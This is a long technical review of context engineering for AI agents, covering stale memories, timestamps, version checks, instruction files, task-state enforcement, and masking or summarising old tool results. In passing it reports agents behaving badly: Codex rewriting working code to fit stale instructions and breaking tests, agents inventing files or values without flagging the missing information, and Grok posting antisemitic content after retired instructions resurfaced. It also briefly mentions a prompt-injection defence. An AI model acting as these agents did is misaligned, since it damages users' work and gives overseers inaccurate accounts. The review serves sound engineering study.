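Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested whether an obsolete fact does harm when the current fact is also in the context. They gave models numbered statements and explained that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one. For each of 74 questions, they used two contexts. One contained the current fact and three unrelated facts, and the other had the obsolete version of the answer in place of one of the unrelated facts.

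With the swap, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for the larger, newer Qwen3-14B. In all 50 of the new errors, the model gave the obsolete value. Both contexts contained four statements, so context length doesn't explain the difference.

The models' world knowledge may explain part of the error, because the updates were invented and the obsolete values were often true. For example, one list correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, then later named Thomas Kyd. Without the older statement, both models answered "Thomas Kyd", so their training alone didn't cause the error. But an older statement may do more damage when it agrees with what a model already knows. A model's training wouldn't support a customer's old address in this way. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) reports that reliance on stale memory doesn't simply fall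 as models grow, so a larger model may not fix the problem.

An outdated memory can override what an agent currently observes. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o, an old model by current standards, cross a simulated frozen lake with holes in the ice. The agent had a note about every square and received an accurate description of the current grid. After the researchers changed about 14% of the squares, making the notes on those squares outdated, the agent fell into a hole in 74.4% of runs, compared with 28.0% when it had no notes. When a separate step first removed the notes that contradicted the current grid, the rate fell to 31.6%.

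That step worked because the model could compare two pieces of text. When GPT-4o received the grid as a picture, it was far worse at identifying outdated notes.

### Timestamps

The simplest way to show whether an item is current is to put a date beside it. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A search for the cyclist's name finds the old and new statements about equally well, because both contain the name. When an ordinary search supplied the context without dates, Qwen2.5-14B answered 55.8% of the questions correctly and GLM-4.6 61.1%. With the year beside each statement, they answered 95.9% and 95.7% correctly.

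Sorting the top matches newest first without showing their dates worked much less well. In Murshed's test, GLM-4.6 rose only to 67.7% and Qwen2.5-14B fell to 32.9%. The current statement was usually at the top, but nothing in the prompt indicated that the order was meaningful.

A date is less useful when the newer information is outside the context. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six notes from earlier work and let them check two against the original records. One note stated a restriction that a later record had withdrawn. The agents rarely checked that note, and in about three-quarters of runs they followed the outdated restriction. Adding the date of the latest record to every note produced no measurable improvement.

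In another version of the test, Nakayashiki added a sentence telling the agents to prefer checking notes that limit one of the possible actions. Decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 16 out of 150 to all 150. The outdated restriction here applied to the most tempting action, so the instruction led agents to the right note, but it might miss other kinds of outdated notes. Agents also checked the critical note in 17% of runs when they could make two checks and in 89% when they could make four.

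In Murshed's test the date only had to show which of two visible statements was newer, whereas Nakayashiki's agents would have had to treat a date as a reason to look something up. Dates can also mislead if the harness records when it stored a fact instead of when the fact became true.

### Version checks

A version number or hash shows whether a source has changed, which a date can't do. Claude Code uses such a check. If a file has changed since the agent read it, Claude Code refuses to overwrite it until the agent reads it again. But the check covers only the file being overwritten, so it never applied in Rapoport's tests, where the agent read a value from one file and wrote it into another.

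The shop could instead build the check into the refund tool. The model would pass the tool the version number of the order record it relied on, and the tool would reject the refund if the database held a later version. Databases have long used this method to stop two people from overwriting each other's changes.

The information behind a decision can go out of date before the decision is carried out, for example when a refund waits overnight for a manager's approval. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) recommends recording what each decision depends on, passing on relevant news while the decision can still change, and checking when each change takes effect.

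A version label that only the model reads does little to stop it from using a tool in an outdated way. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents use a tool successfully once, then changed the tool without telling them. In one case, a calendar's "attendees" field became "guests". The agents often repeated their earlier call, which the calendar accepted, saving an event with no participants. Across several such changes, agents with out-of-date experience succeeded 46% of the time when the documentation was complete. Adding an update notice and a version number in every tool description raised this only to 50%.

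When the documentation was incomplete, agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 23% of tasks, compared with 63% for agents with no experience. But experience that was still valid raised success to 100%, so discarding all experience would also lower success. The effect of memory also varies by model. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test in which some tool commands stop working, a memory cut the outdated calls made by Qwen 3.6 27B from 3.67 to 2.05 per task but raised those made by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2.38 to 2.76.

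### Rereading before action

An agent can reread a source without any record of versions. The cost is an extra call, which is worth paying if the record is likely enough to have changed. Suppose that order records change at a constant average rate of 0.3 times a day. The probability that a record is stale after *t* days is then

*p*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.3*t*)

For a two-day-old record this is about 45%. If fetching a record costs $2 and a wrong refund costs $480, as before, and any change would make the refund wrong, then rereading is worth the cost when *p*(*t*) is greater than 2/480, or about 0.4%, which happens after about 20 minutes. These numbers are invented, and real orders don't change at a constant rate. But the calculation shows why an agent should nearly always reread before an action that would be expensive to get wrong, while a chat about opening hours may need no check.

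The position of an instruction to check can matter more than its wording. When Xu and colleagues put an instruction to read the documentation in the system prompt, success fell from 46% to 29%, because agents followed it in the first task but not in the second. The same instruction at the end of the user's request raised success to 99%, but it made almost no difference when the documentation didn't contain the answer.

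In that situation, agents did better when Xu and colleagues told them to read back what the service had stored after each change and correct any mismatch. This raised success from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation, and from 46% to 91% with complete documentation. With complete documentation, these agents needed 6.5 model calls per task, compared with 2.9 for agents whose experience was still valid. Checking afterwards suits changes the agent can correct, such as a calendar entry, but the agent has to check before issuing a refund or deleting a database.

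### Replacing a memory when new evidence arrives

Rereading can't repair the note about the neighbour, because its source hasn't changed. The alternative is to revise old memories whenever new evidence comes in, which Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, the last system in the table of STALE results, to do. For each new message, a language model looks through the stored memories on the same subject and on subjects that the new information might affect. It then decides whether to keep each memory, mark it as stale, replace it or record that the current state is unknown. The system can't later base an answer on a memory marked as stale.

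With CUPMem, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. False-premise questions contributed the most to the gain, slightly more than direct questions. GPT-4o-mini's planning scores were still lower than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system. The same researchers designed CUPMem and the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful.

Murshed isolated the benefit of removing old versions by comparing two memory stores that returned the same statement first for all 468 questions. One store kept every older version and returned those too, while the other had replaced them. When no dates were shown, Qwen2.5-14B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with the first store and 98.3% with the second. When dates were shown, it scored 98.3% with both stores. Showing reliable dates can therefore work as well as replacing old versions.

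To replace a memory, the software has to recognise that two statements describe the same fact. Murshed tested a method that matched exact names. When every statement used the full name, the search put the current fact first for 97.2% of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the figure fell to 16.9%. Language models can judge this more flexibly, but they also make mistakes. In a subset of 150 facts, a method that let Qwen2.5-14B edit the stored memories deleted some memories about people the new statement didn't mention. For 13.3% of the facts, the search no longer returned any version.

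Overwriting also makes such mistakes permanent, as *MoM* (2026) points out. Even a correct replacement can lose something useful, because the cyclist's leg will heal and the old routine may apply again. Keeping the old memory and marking it as inactive is safer, provided that the search uses the mark. Graphiti, a widely used memory system, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts in Murshed's test, but its default search ignored the marks. When Murshed put the valid facts first, answer accuracy rose from 59.3% to 89.3%. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports a similar problem with a memory that stored dated versions of each fact. That memory scored 72 out of 81 because old values came back into the model's context, while a history written as ordinary prose scored 79.

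When the shop's customer moves, the harness could mark the note about no. 9 as inactive, keep it out of the context, and have the agent ask where to leave the next parcel.

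## Choosing what enters the context

Marking the note about no. 9 as inactive works only if the harness checks the mark each time it builds a context. This check is part of deciding whether to add an item at all. Keeping a faulty item out is usually easier than repairing it, since correcting the item doesn't change conclusions the model has already drawn from it. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from coding agents and simulated office work, and none of it tests null fields separately.

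### An admission test

Before the harness adds a kind of item, its developer can ask five questions:

1. What decision does the item serve?
2. What does it mean, including its units and what a blank stands for?
3. How current is it?
4. Where did it come from, and who could have written it?
5. When should it leave?

No experiment appears to have tested this list as a whole, so it is a working rule. The developer should answer the questions in advance, in code, because a model could answer them at each call only after the item is already in its context.

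Take Tuesday's record of order 5512 on Thursday, when the customer reports a broken cup and asks for a refund.

| Field | Decision it serves | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| order_id | Which order to refund | Include it |
| status, delivered_at | Whether the parcel has arrived | Fetch both again |
| total | How much to refund | Include it as $10.00 |
| refund_id | Whether the shop has already paid | Fetch it again and explain a null |
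| hold_code | None | Leave it out |
| customer_note | None, now that the parcel has arrived | Leave it out |

The model would then receive this:

```json
{"order_id": "5512", "status": "delivered", "delivered_at": "2026-12-02",
 "total": "10.00 USD", "refund": "none issued",
 "source": "orders database", "read_at": "2026-12-03T10:14Z"}
```

The new record is about as long as the old one, but every field now has a use and a clear meaning. The harness can handle the fifth question by dropping the record once the refund is complete, without telling the model. The answers depend on the agent's job. An agent that arranges deliveries would need the customer's note and the hold code, but not the total.

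### Selecting fields from a tool response

The simplest way to select fields is to list the useful ones in the tool's code and copy only those. This can remove a lot of text. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) tested how well models read tool responses that averaged between 24,000 and 74,000 characters. A fixed list suits the refund agent, whose needs are predictable, but not an agent that has to answer all kinds of questions.

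The model can choose the fields itself. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes one procedure, designed as a security measure:

1. The model decides to call a tool and writes down the minimum data it expects to need, with the type and format of each value.
2. The harness runs the tool.
3. In a further call, a model extracts the listed values from the result, under an instruction not to make any up.

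The model returns "None" when it can't find a value. That doesn't show the agent whether the source lacked the value or the extraction missed it, so the harness should add a status, as it should for any other null.

In *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), the model writes a short Python function that extracts only the answer from a tool's JSON response. Asked how many refunds a customer has had this year, it could write a function that filters the records by date and counts them, so only the count enters the context. But if the search tool had returned only 50 of 73 refunds, the count would be wrong and the agent would not see that records were missing. The tool's totals and any warnings should therefore bypass the function and always reach the agent.

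Selecting parts of the original is safer than summarizing it, at least for code. Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, found that agents resolved as many issues with compressed context as with whole files, using a third of the tokens. Prose summaries were enough to answer only 4 of 45 questions about what the code does, compared with 27 for the code itself. Summaries written by a leading model scored no better than those written by a very small one.

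### Fetching data and tools on demand

An agent can also start with references instead of data. Anthropic's guide to context engineering calls this a "just in time" approach. The context holds file paths, stored queries or links, and the agent uses a tool to load the contents when it needs them. Names, sizes and dates help it decide which to load. The data is fresher because the agent reads it shortly before using it. However, searching takes time, and the agent has to realise it should look.

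Agents often don't open information that is available on demand. The software company Vercel packaged documentation for its web framework as a "skill", a set of instructions and documents that an agent can open when a task calls for it. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that the agent never opened the skill in 56% of test cases. According to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*, the success rate was at most 79% with the skill, compared with 100% with a compressed index of the documentation in a file that was always in the context. These are one company's tests of one framework, but they suggest keeping a short index in the context and loading the details on demand.

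Each entry in such an index should include a reason to open the document. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) uses the term "blind reference" for a path with no explanation, which an agent may ignore or follow for no benefit. "Read refunds.md before refunding more than $100" is better than the bare file name.

Zhu and colleagues recommend loading established constraints before the work begins, because an agent that discovers a rule halfway through may already have broken it. For example, the shop's requirement for a photo of the damage should be in the context from the first call, but the agent can look up the courier's opening hours when it needs them.

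The same method works for tools. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Claude Code keeps the full definitions of some tools out of the context until the agent searches for them. A refund agent with three tools would gain little from this, but a shop with 60 could keep a few common ones loaded and let the agent search for the rest. Searching doesn't make a confusing set of tools clearer, though. Anthropic's guide points out that if an engineer can't say which of two tools fits a situation, an agent can't be expected to do better.

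### Cutting a system prompt by 80%

In the same July 2026 article, Anthropic states that it removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Much of the old text was firm rules that had prevented mistakes by earlier models. One rule was to write no comments in code by default and never more than one short line. The new instruction is to match the surrounding code. Anthropic had also found single requests in which the system prompt, the skills and the user gave contradictory instructions about comments. The model usually worked out what the user wanted, but it had to reason more.

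Some of the removed text moved elsewhere. Guidance on code review and verification became skills, and instructions for using tools went into the tool descriptions. The agent can still receive part of the removed 80% when a task calls for it.

The result is good evidence that Claude Code's prompt contained a lot that these models didn't need for the tested work. It is much weaker evidence about other agents. Anthropic published no scores and didn't name the evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how small a loss the evaluations would have detected. Rules against rare but serious errors are especially hard to judge this way. If a rule prevents an error that would otherwise occur in one task in 1,000, the error has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of never appearing in a test of 500 tasks without the rule.

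Whether a rule is needed also depends on whether the model can infer it. A capable model can infer a project's comment style from its code, but it can't infer from an order record that a shop wants a photo before paying a refund. Older or smaller models may still need the general rules. A developer who wants to copy Anthropic should remove instructions in batches and, after each batch, test the model that will do the work, including on the rare cases the rules were written to cover.

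### What instruction files add

The instruction files that coding agents load in every session are usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026), a study from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, tested whether these files help. It used 300 established tasks from popular Python projects that had no such file, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task without a file, with a model-generated file and, for the new tasks, with the developers' file.

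| File, compared with none | Change in success rate | p-value | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, established tasks | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Model-written, new tasks | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developer-written, new tasks | +2.4% | 0.21 | +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038). The files did affect how the agents worked. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. Many files included a project overview, but it didn't help agents reach the relevant code any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that a file should contain only requirements the agent can't find elsewhere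 in the project.

All the tasks were in Python, which models know well, and success was measured by whether the code passed tests. A file that made agents follow a team's conventions or avoid a security mistake could be valuable without changing that measure. The models tested are also about a year old.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with two agents, but the study was small enough that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The near misses were usually caused by faulty design or programming, which no file would have fixed. However, when one file warned that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per task instead of 3.67.

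An average over whole files also hides the effects of individual lines. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) tested three real lines that had become outdated when the code moved. Two Claude models fixed 22 bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed, in 732 runs total. One line gave a test command for a folder that no longer existed, and agents followed it in 78 of 80 runs. The command ran no tests, but the agents had piped its output to another command that succeeded, so Claude Code didn't flag an error. In 19 of Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the first check of the fix tested nothing.

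The agents still fixed nearly every bug, so the problem would not have shown up in a score based on success. Sonnet made 7.8 tool calls per task with the outdated command, 5.8 with the corrected one and 7.8 with none. Deleting the line saved no tool calls because the agent then had to work out how to run the tests. Another outdated line named a location that none of the tasks required, and no agent went there. No agent corrected the instruction file in any run, so agents in later sessions would read the same wrong command.

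Outdated conventions can do more damage, because following them changes the code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested agents on 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex instead changed working code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those 20 the original tests no longer passed.

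Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's instruction file giving existing code precedence over documentation when they conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped. In every project, however, the file was the outdated source. If a team has just adopted a new convention and hasn't yet converted its old code, the same sentence would lead agents to keep using the old convention. A date beside each instruction, or a check that warns when code changes and its documentation doesn't, would help in both cases. *Codified Context* (2026) describes such a check in a project where outdated documents had at least twice led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes.

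### Deprecated instructions in Grok

Retired instructions can also come back. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic comments on X and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the team's explanation that a 7 July update to code Grok depended on unexpectedly added "a set of deprecated instructions", which affected how it interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. The team later removed the deprecated code and restructured the system.

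The team ran ablations, which are removal tests like those described earlier, to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025) quotes the Grok account's summary of the results, which identified three lines. One described the chatbot as unafraid of offending politically correct people, another told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. The instruction about tone led Grok to continue the hate speech in threads that already contained it. A reviewer who read that line without seeing such a thread might well have approved it.

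The explanation comes from the company responsible, and the quoted statements include no figures. Another possible cause is a current instruction that xAI had added deliberately. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". So xAI has confirmed that retired text reached the model, but it is uncertain how much of the behaviour that text caused. The fifth question of the admission test addresses the problem of retired text. If each instruction has an owner and an end date, the harness can reject any that have expired, regardless of which code tries to add them.

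### Keeping task state outside the transcript

Task state is the record of which steps are done, blocked, cancelled or still to do. In a simple agent it exists only in the transcript, so a refund agent, for example, has to find the message about an earlier payment and conclude that it shouldn't pay again. Software outside the model can keep this record instead and update it only when a tool confirms that something happened.

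Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested what the software should do with such a record. Their simulated user directs a purchasing project over 44 turns, asks for steps out of order, cancels one and sometimes mentions finished steps again. The agent should do each step once, unless the user orders it redone, and a single mistake makes the whole episode a failure. The researchers compared four conditions:

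- **Transcript:** the agent has only the plan and the conversation.
- **Checklist:** each turn also includes an accurate list showing the status of every step.
- **Directive:** the software works out which step the user means and adds an instruction, such as that the step is already done.
- **Enforcement:** the software adds the instruction and also rejects any action that breaks the rules.

The table shows the percentage of successful episodes for projects with ten steps, out of 128 in each condition.

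| Condition | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 25 | 38 | 80 |
| Checklist | 32 | 55 | 80 |
| Directive | 68 | 84 | 88 |
| Enforcement | 98 | 98 | 95 |

Without reasoning, agents often failed even when the context contained accurate information. In one episode, the user mentioned a finished step under a new work-order number, and the agent repeated the step even though the checklist marked it as done. In the shop, that would mean paying a refund twice. With the larger model, an agent that kept its own checklist succeeded in 70% of episodes, compared with 55% for an agent that received a perfect one. This may be because writing down a status makes the model more likely to act on it.

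The gap between directives and enforcement is less certain for the larger model. The scoring counted a refusal that quoted a step's completion code as completing the step. Under a more lenient count, the difference was no longer significant.

Enforcement depends on an accurate record. When Zhang and colleagues introduced an average of 0.8 errors per episode into the record, success fell from 98% to 72%, and with 6.5 errors it fell to 6%. When another model reworded the user's requests, the software sometimes picked the wrong step, and success with enforcement fell from 100% to 78%. In a separate benchmark, where the agent had to judge from free text whether a task was due, the smaller model scored 0.63 with the transcript alone and 0.55 when the software's judgement was enforced.

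The simulated users were always cooperative and the record covered only simple rules, but the pattern suggests a sensible way for the shop to divide work between its software and the agent. The shop's database can establish whether a refund for order 5512 already exists, so the refund tool should block a second one. Deciding whether a photo shows a broken cup takes judgement, so the software should show the agent the evidence and let it decide or ask a person.

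### Briefing a separate agent

A long search can fill the context with material that the main agent needs only to reach the result. The main agent can give such work to a sub-agent, a separate agent with its own context. It writes a brief with the question, the relevant facts and rules, and the form the answer should take, and the sub-agent returns only its conclusion. Anthropic reports that a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

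Writing a brief for a sub-agent also means choosing what enters its context, and the brief can leave out too much. Suppose the refund agent asks a sub-agent whether a photo shows a broken cup, but doesn't mention that the customer ordered a blue one. The sub-agent may correctly answer yes about a photo of a white cup. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) call it a handoff gap when the main agent has a current fact that the sub-agent never receives. In their small exploratory runs, dividing a task among sub-agents did harm when changes in one part had to agree with changes in another, but not when the parts were independent. A sub-agent should therefore also return the evidence for its answer, such as the colour of the cup it saw.

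### Facts the agent cannot know it lacks

Any method of keeping text out can also keep out something the agent needs. Mohammadi and colleagues measured this effect by inventing four software libraries and asking models to convert programs from an old version of each to a new one, with 12 requirements per conversion. Without the rules or the source files, the models met none of the requirements in any of 154 trials. When the prompt included them, the models met at least nine in 299 of 300 trials.

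The failures aren't surprising, since no model could have guessed invented rules. As with values missing from tool results, the models often made up a file or guessed a value and carried on. Some models reported in every trial that they were blocked, and others never did, so a developer can't rely on the agent to report that its context is missing information.

A model may also fill a gap with something it learned in training. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing an early Pokémon game in which the player has to bribe a thirsty guard with lemonade. The model spent many hours looking for tea, which is what the guard wants in a later remake.

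Search doesn't reliably find facts missing from the context, because a fact can matter to a request without resembling it. For example, a customer who asks a shop to send a new cup may have mentioned in spring that they would move abroad in December. The two messages share few words, so a similarity search may not connect them. *Keep It InMind* (2026), a benchmark for such cases, attributes the difference between scores of 84.0% and 16.0% to leading memory systems' failure to find such facts. The same systems recalled the same facts up to 100% of the time when asked for them directly. The paper doesn't recommend loading a customer's whole profile on every turn, since that exposes more private information.

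The argument for keeping the context short is based on evidence that related but irrelevant text causes errors, contradictory instructions make the model reason more, and extra files raise costs. But adding a fact that the agent needs seems to carry little risk. Mohammadi and colleagues found that models used a supplied fact as reliably when it was at the far end of a 128,000-character context as when it was right beside the place where they needed it. In their exploratory runs, irrelevant material did harm only when it was inside files that the agent had to read anyway.

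When in doubt, a developer should include anything that limits what the agent may do, and be stricter with background material. A short pointer to omitted material takes only a few tokens and at least lets the agent know the material exists. For example, the customer's note failed the admission test for the refund agent's record because the note concerned delivery. But the note is free text, and the customer may since have added that the card they paid with is closed. The harness could replace the note with a line such as "customer_note: changed on Wednesday, not shown, open it before choosing where to send money".

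## Clearing old material: masking, summarising and starting afresh

Even if a harness adds only useful items to the context, the agent will stop needing some of them as it works. A 4,000-token list of past refunds, for example, is no longer useful once the agent has counted them. Researchers have tested ways of clearing such material in coding, web search and office tasks, usually by removing whole tool results, but none of the tests measures the effect of null fields separately.

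### Context rot

One reason to clear old material is that the context window fills up. Another is context rot, the decline in a model's accuracy as its context grows. Tirmazi and colleagues call the length beyond which this decline is unacceptable the "effective context window". It is often much shorter than the official window.

The database company Chroma published tests of context rot in 2025. According to *MatClaw* (Zhang and Yakobson, 2026), they showed that longer input alone lowers performance, whether or not the added text is relevant. Zhang and Yakobson cap the context of their materials research agent at 200,000 tokens, even for models that accept 1 million, partly because of such results and partly because of their own tests.

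Newer results are less uniform. In tests described earlier, long stretches of made-up words hardly changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy, and distance didn't stop models from using a supplied fact. The damage depends on the model, the task and the added text, so developers can't decide when to clear old material from the token count alone.

### Five clearing policies

| Policy | Usual trigger | What it removes | What it leaves | Can the agent recover the original? |
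|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The context passes a size limit | The oldest messages | The newest messages | Only by repeating the work |
| Observation masking | A tool result reaches a set age | The content of the result | The agent's reasoning and requests, and a placeholder | By repeating the request |
| Compaction | The context passes a size limit | Older history | A summary, often with the newest messages | Not from the summary |
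| Structured eviction | The context passes a size limit | Finished work, in a fixed order | The user's messages and the current work | By checking the files or searching again |
| Fresh context with a handoff note | A task or phase ends | The whole history | A note for the next session | Through any file paths or links in the note |

Real agents often combine these policies. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, Codex and Gemini CLI rely on summaries, while Claude Code and OpenCode can also shorten or remove old tool results. Zhang and Yakobson's agent divides its history into four zones by age. It keeps the newest messages whole, shortens the next-newest tool results to their beginning and end, replaces older results with placeholders, and removes the oldest messages entirely.

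Most harnesses keep the full history on disk, but that doesn't help an agent that never receives it. Summarising the full history again for every question would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history costs $13 to produce with Claude Fable 5 and takes about 26 minutes to write. In Zhang and Yakobson's cheaper method, the agent writes a one-line summary of each step as it works, and can later search these lines and load any step in full.

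Structured eviction needs more explanation. In the version that Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, describe, the agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action, and lists the exploration that each action relied on. When the context exceeds its budget, the harness works through the finished stretches in order:

1. It removes the oldest action first, because the result of an action, such as an edited file, still exists outside the context.
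2. It removes exploration only after it has removed every action that relied on it. Within a stretch, long search results go before shorter outputs, and a short description of what the agent learned stays.
3. It stops as soon as the context fits the budget, and never removes the user's messages.

The procedure makes no model calls, so it can't introduce the errors a model might make in a summary. But it depends on the agent labelling its work correctly.

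### A ten-step history

Suppose the customer with the broken cup has asked for a refund and the agent has taken ten steps. The system prompt, tool descriptions and customer's message take up 2,000 tokens, and each step adds 100 tokens for the agent's reasoning and request. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Step | What the agent did | Tokens in the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the refund rules | 3,000 |
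| 2 | Fetched order 5512 | 500 |
| 3 | Listed the customer's past refunds | 4,000 |
| 4 | Checked the photo of the cup | 600 |
| 5 | Tried to refund the card, which turned out to be closed | 200 |
| 6 | Searched the help pages for closed cards | 5,000 |
| 7 | Read the page on bank transfers | 2,500 |
| 8 | Read the customer's recent messages | 2,000 |
| 9 | Looked up the customer's bank details | 900 |
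| 10 | Fetched order 5512 again | 500 |

The context now has 22,200 tokens, and the agent has to decide how to pay.

| Policy | Tokens left | Does the context show that the card refund failed? |
|---|---|---|
| No clearing | 22,200 | Yes |
| Truncation to the last three steps | 5,700 | No |
| Masking all but the last three results | 6,540 | Only by inference |
| Compaction of steps 1–7 into 600 tokens | 6,300 | If the summary mentions it |
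| Structured eviction with a budget of 10,000 | 8,460 | Only by inference |
| Fresh context with a 500-token note | 2,500 | If the note mentions it |

After truncation, the agent may well try the card again. It has also lost the refund rules, and a summary can lose them too. With masking, the agent can see that it requested a card refund and then searched for closed cards, so it can probably work out what happened. Compaction leaves slightly fewer tokens than masking does at 20 tokens per placeholder, but the model that writes the summary has to read 16,500 tokens first.

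Structured eviction removes the failed payment first. It then replaces steps 1 to 4 with a description of about 60 tokens, deletes the search results from step 6, and stops. Removing actions first makes sense when the action is a file edit, because the agent can open the file and see the change. But a failed payment changes nothing in the order record, so the context may have been the only place where the agent could learn about it.

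Starting afresh gives by far the shortest context, but the agent relies on the note for what happened earlier. It resembles compaction, especially in some software that replaces the entire history with a summary. In practice, the two usually differ in timing, since a person or agent can start afresh when a task is finished, while compaction often interrupts one.

### The masking rule

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, write an agent's history as a series of turns, each consisting of reasoning *r*, an action *a* and an observation *o*. Before turn *t*, masking leaves every *r* and *a* alone and replaces each observation *o*ᵢ with

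*o*′ᵢ = *o*ᵢ if *i* ≥ *t* − *K*, and a placeholder otherwise

where *K* is the number of recent observations to keep. In the example, the agent is about to take step 11 and *K* is 3, so the results of steps 8, 9 and 10 stay. The context still grows by about 120 tokens per step, because the agent's own text and the placeholders accumulate. Masking therefore delays the point at which the window fills up but doesn't prevent it.

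The version in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* also keeps any observation that contains an error. In the example, this exception would keep the message about the closed card and add 180 tokens.

Because the rule goes by age rather than relevance, it hides the refund rules, which the agent still needs, and keeps the customer's recent messages even if they contain nothing useful. Lindenbauer and colleagues point out that a window of recent results may also include the old contents of a file the agent has since changed.

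### When masking helps search agents

*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* reports tests of this rule on open models with 4 billion to 284 billion parameters. The agents answered hard research questions by searching, opening pages and looking for text in them. They kept their five most recent observations. The pages stayed in storage, so an agent could reopen one after the harness masked it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in some of the tests.

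| Model | Search setting | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Keyword search | 23.6 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Search tool built for agents | 62.9 | 74.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Search tool built for agents | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | Search tool built for agents | 80.7 | 79.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Live web (GAIA benchmark) | 72.8 | 68.0 |

With keyword search, the agents found little of the evidence they needed, which limited how much removing other text could help. The largest gain, 11.7 points, came when a good search tool found the evidence but the model had trouble separating it from the rest. Models that already answered most questions correctly gained little or lost accuracy. The largest loss in the study was 4.8 points on GAIA, but the scores suggest a test of 103 questions. If so, the loss is only five questions and could be chance.

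Size alone doesn't predict the effect. Qwen3.6-35B has the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen3.5-35B, but gained only 3.7 points with the same search tool. Strong models can still benefit, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max did when it rose from 80.5% to 84.3%.

The researchers looked for the mechanism in the models' attention and behaviour. Observations made up over 85% of the text in the context, but across three combinations of model and search tool they received only 25.6% of the attention, compared with 53.7% for the agent's own earlier reasoning. The latest observation received about 10%, the one before it 1.7%, and older ones about 0.7% each. When the agents reopened pages, they mostly chose the newest or the very first, and seldom one from the middle. So masking mostly removed text that the agents had stopped using. (Low attention is weak evidence by itself, as the experiments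 with added sentences about computers showed.)

Masking also frees space for more work. With masking, Qwen3.5-35B made 53.5 more tool calls per question and newly got about three questions right for every one it newly got wrong. GPT-OSS-120B made 68.7 more calls, but its gains and losses were about equal. When masking caused an error, the agent had typically used many more turns searching for pages again. Masking can therefore reduce the tokens used per call but increase the total over the whole run.

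A different experiment also suggests that strong agents need less clearing. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes software that learns to manage a particular agent's context. In tests with four agents, it learned to compress the weaker agents' history in nearly every round, while for the stronger ones it intervened later and kept more of the original text. A fixed summarising policy helped the weaker agents but made the strongest one perform worse.

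### Masking and summarising in software repair

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared masking with compaction on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Both methods kept the last ten turns intact. The compacting agent summarised 21 older turns at a time, and the masking agent replaced older observations with placeholders. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

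| Model | No clearing | Masking | Compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
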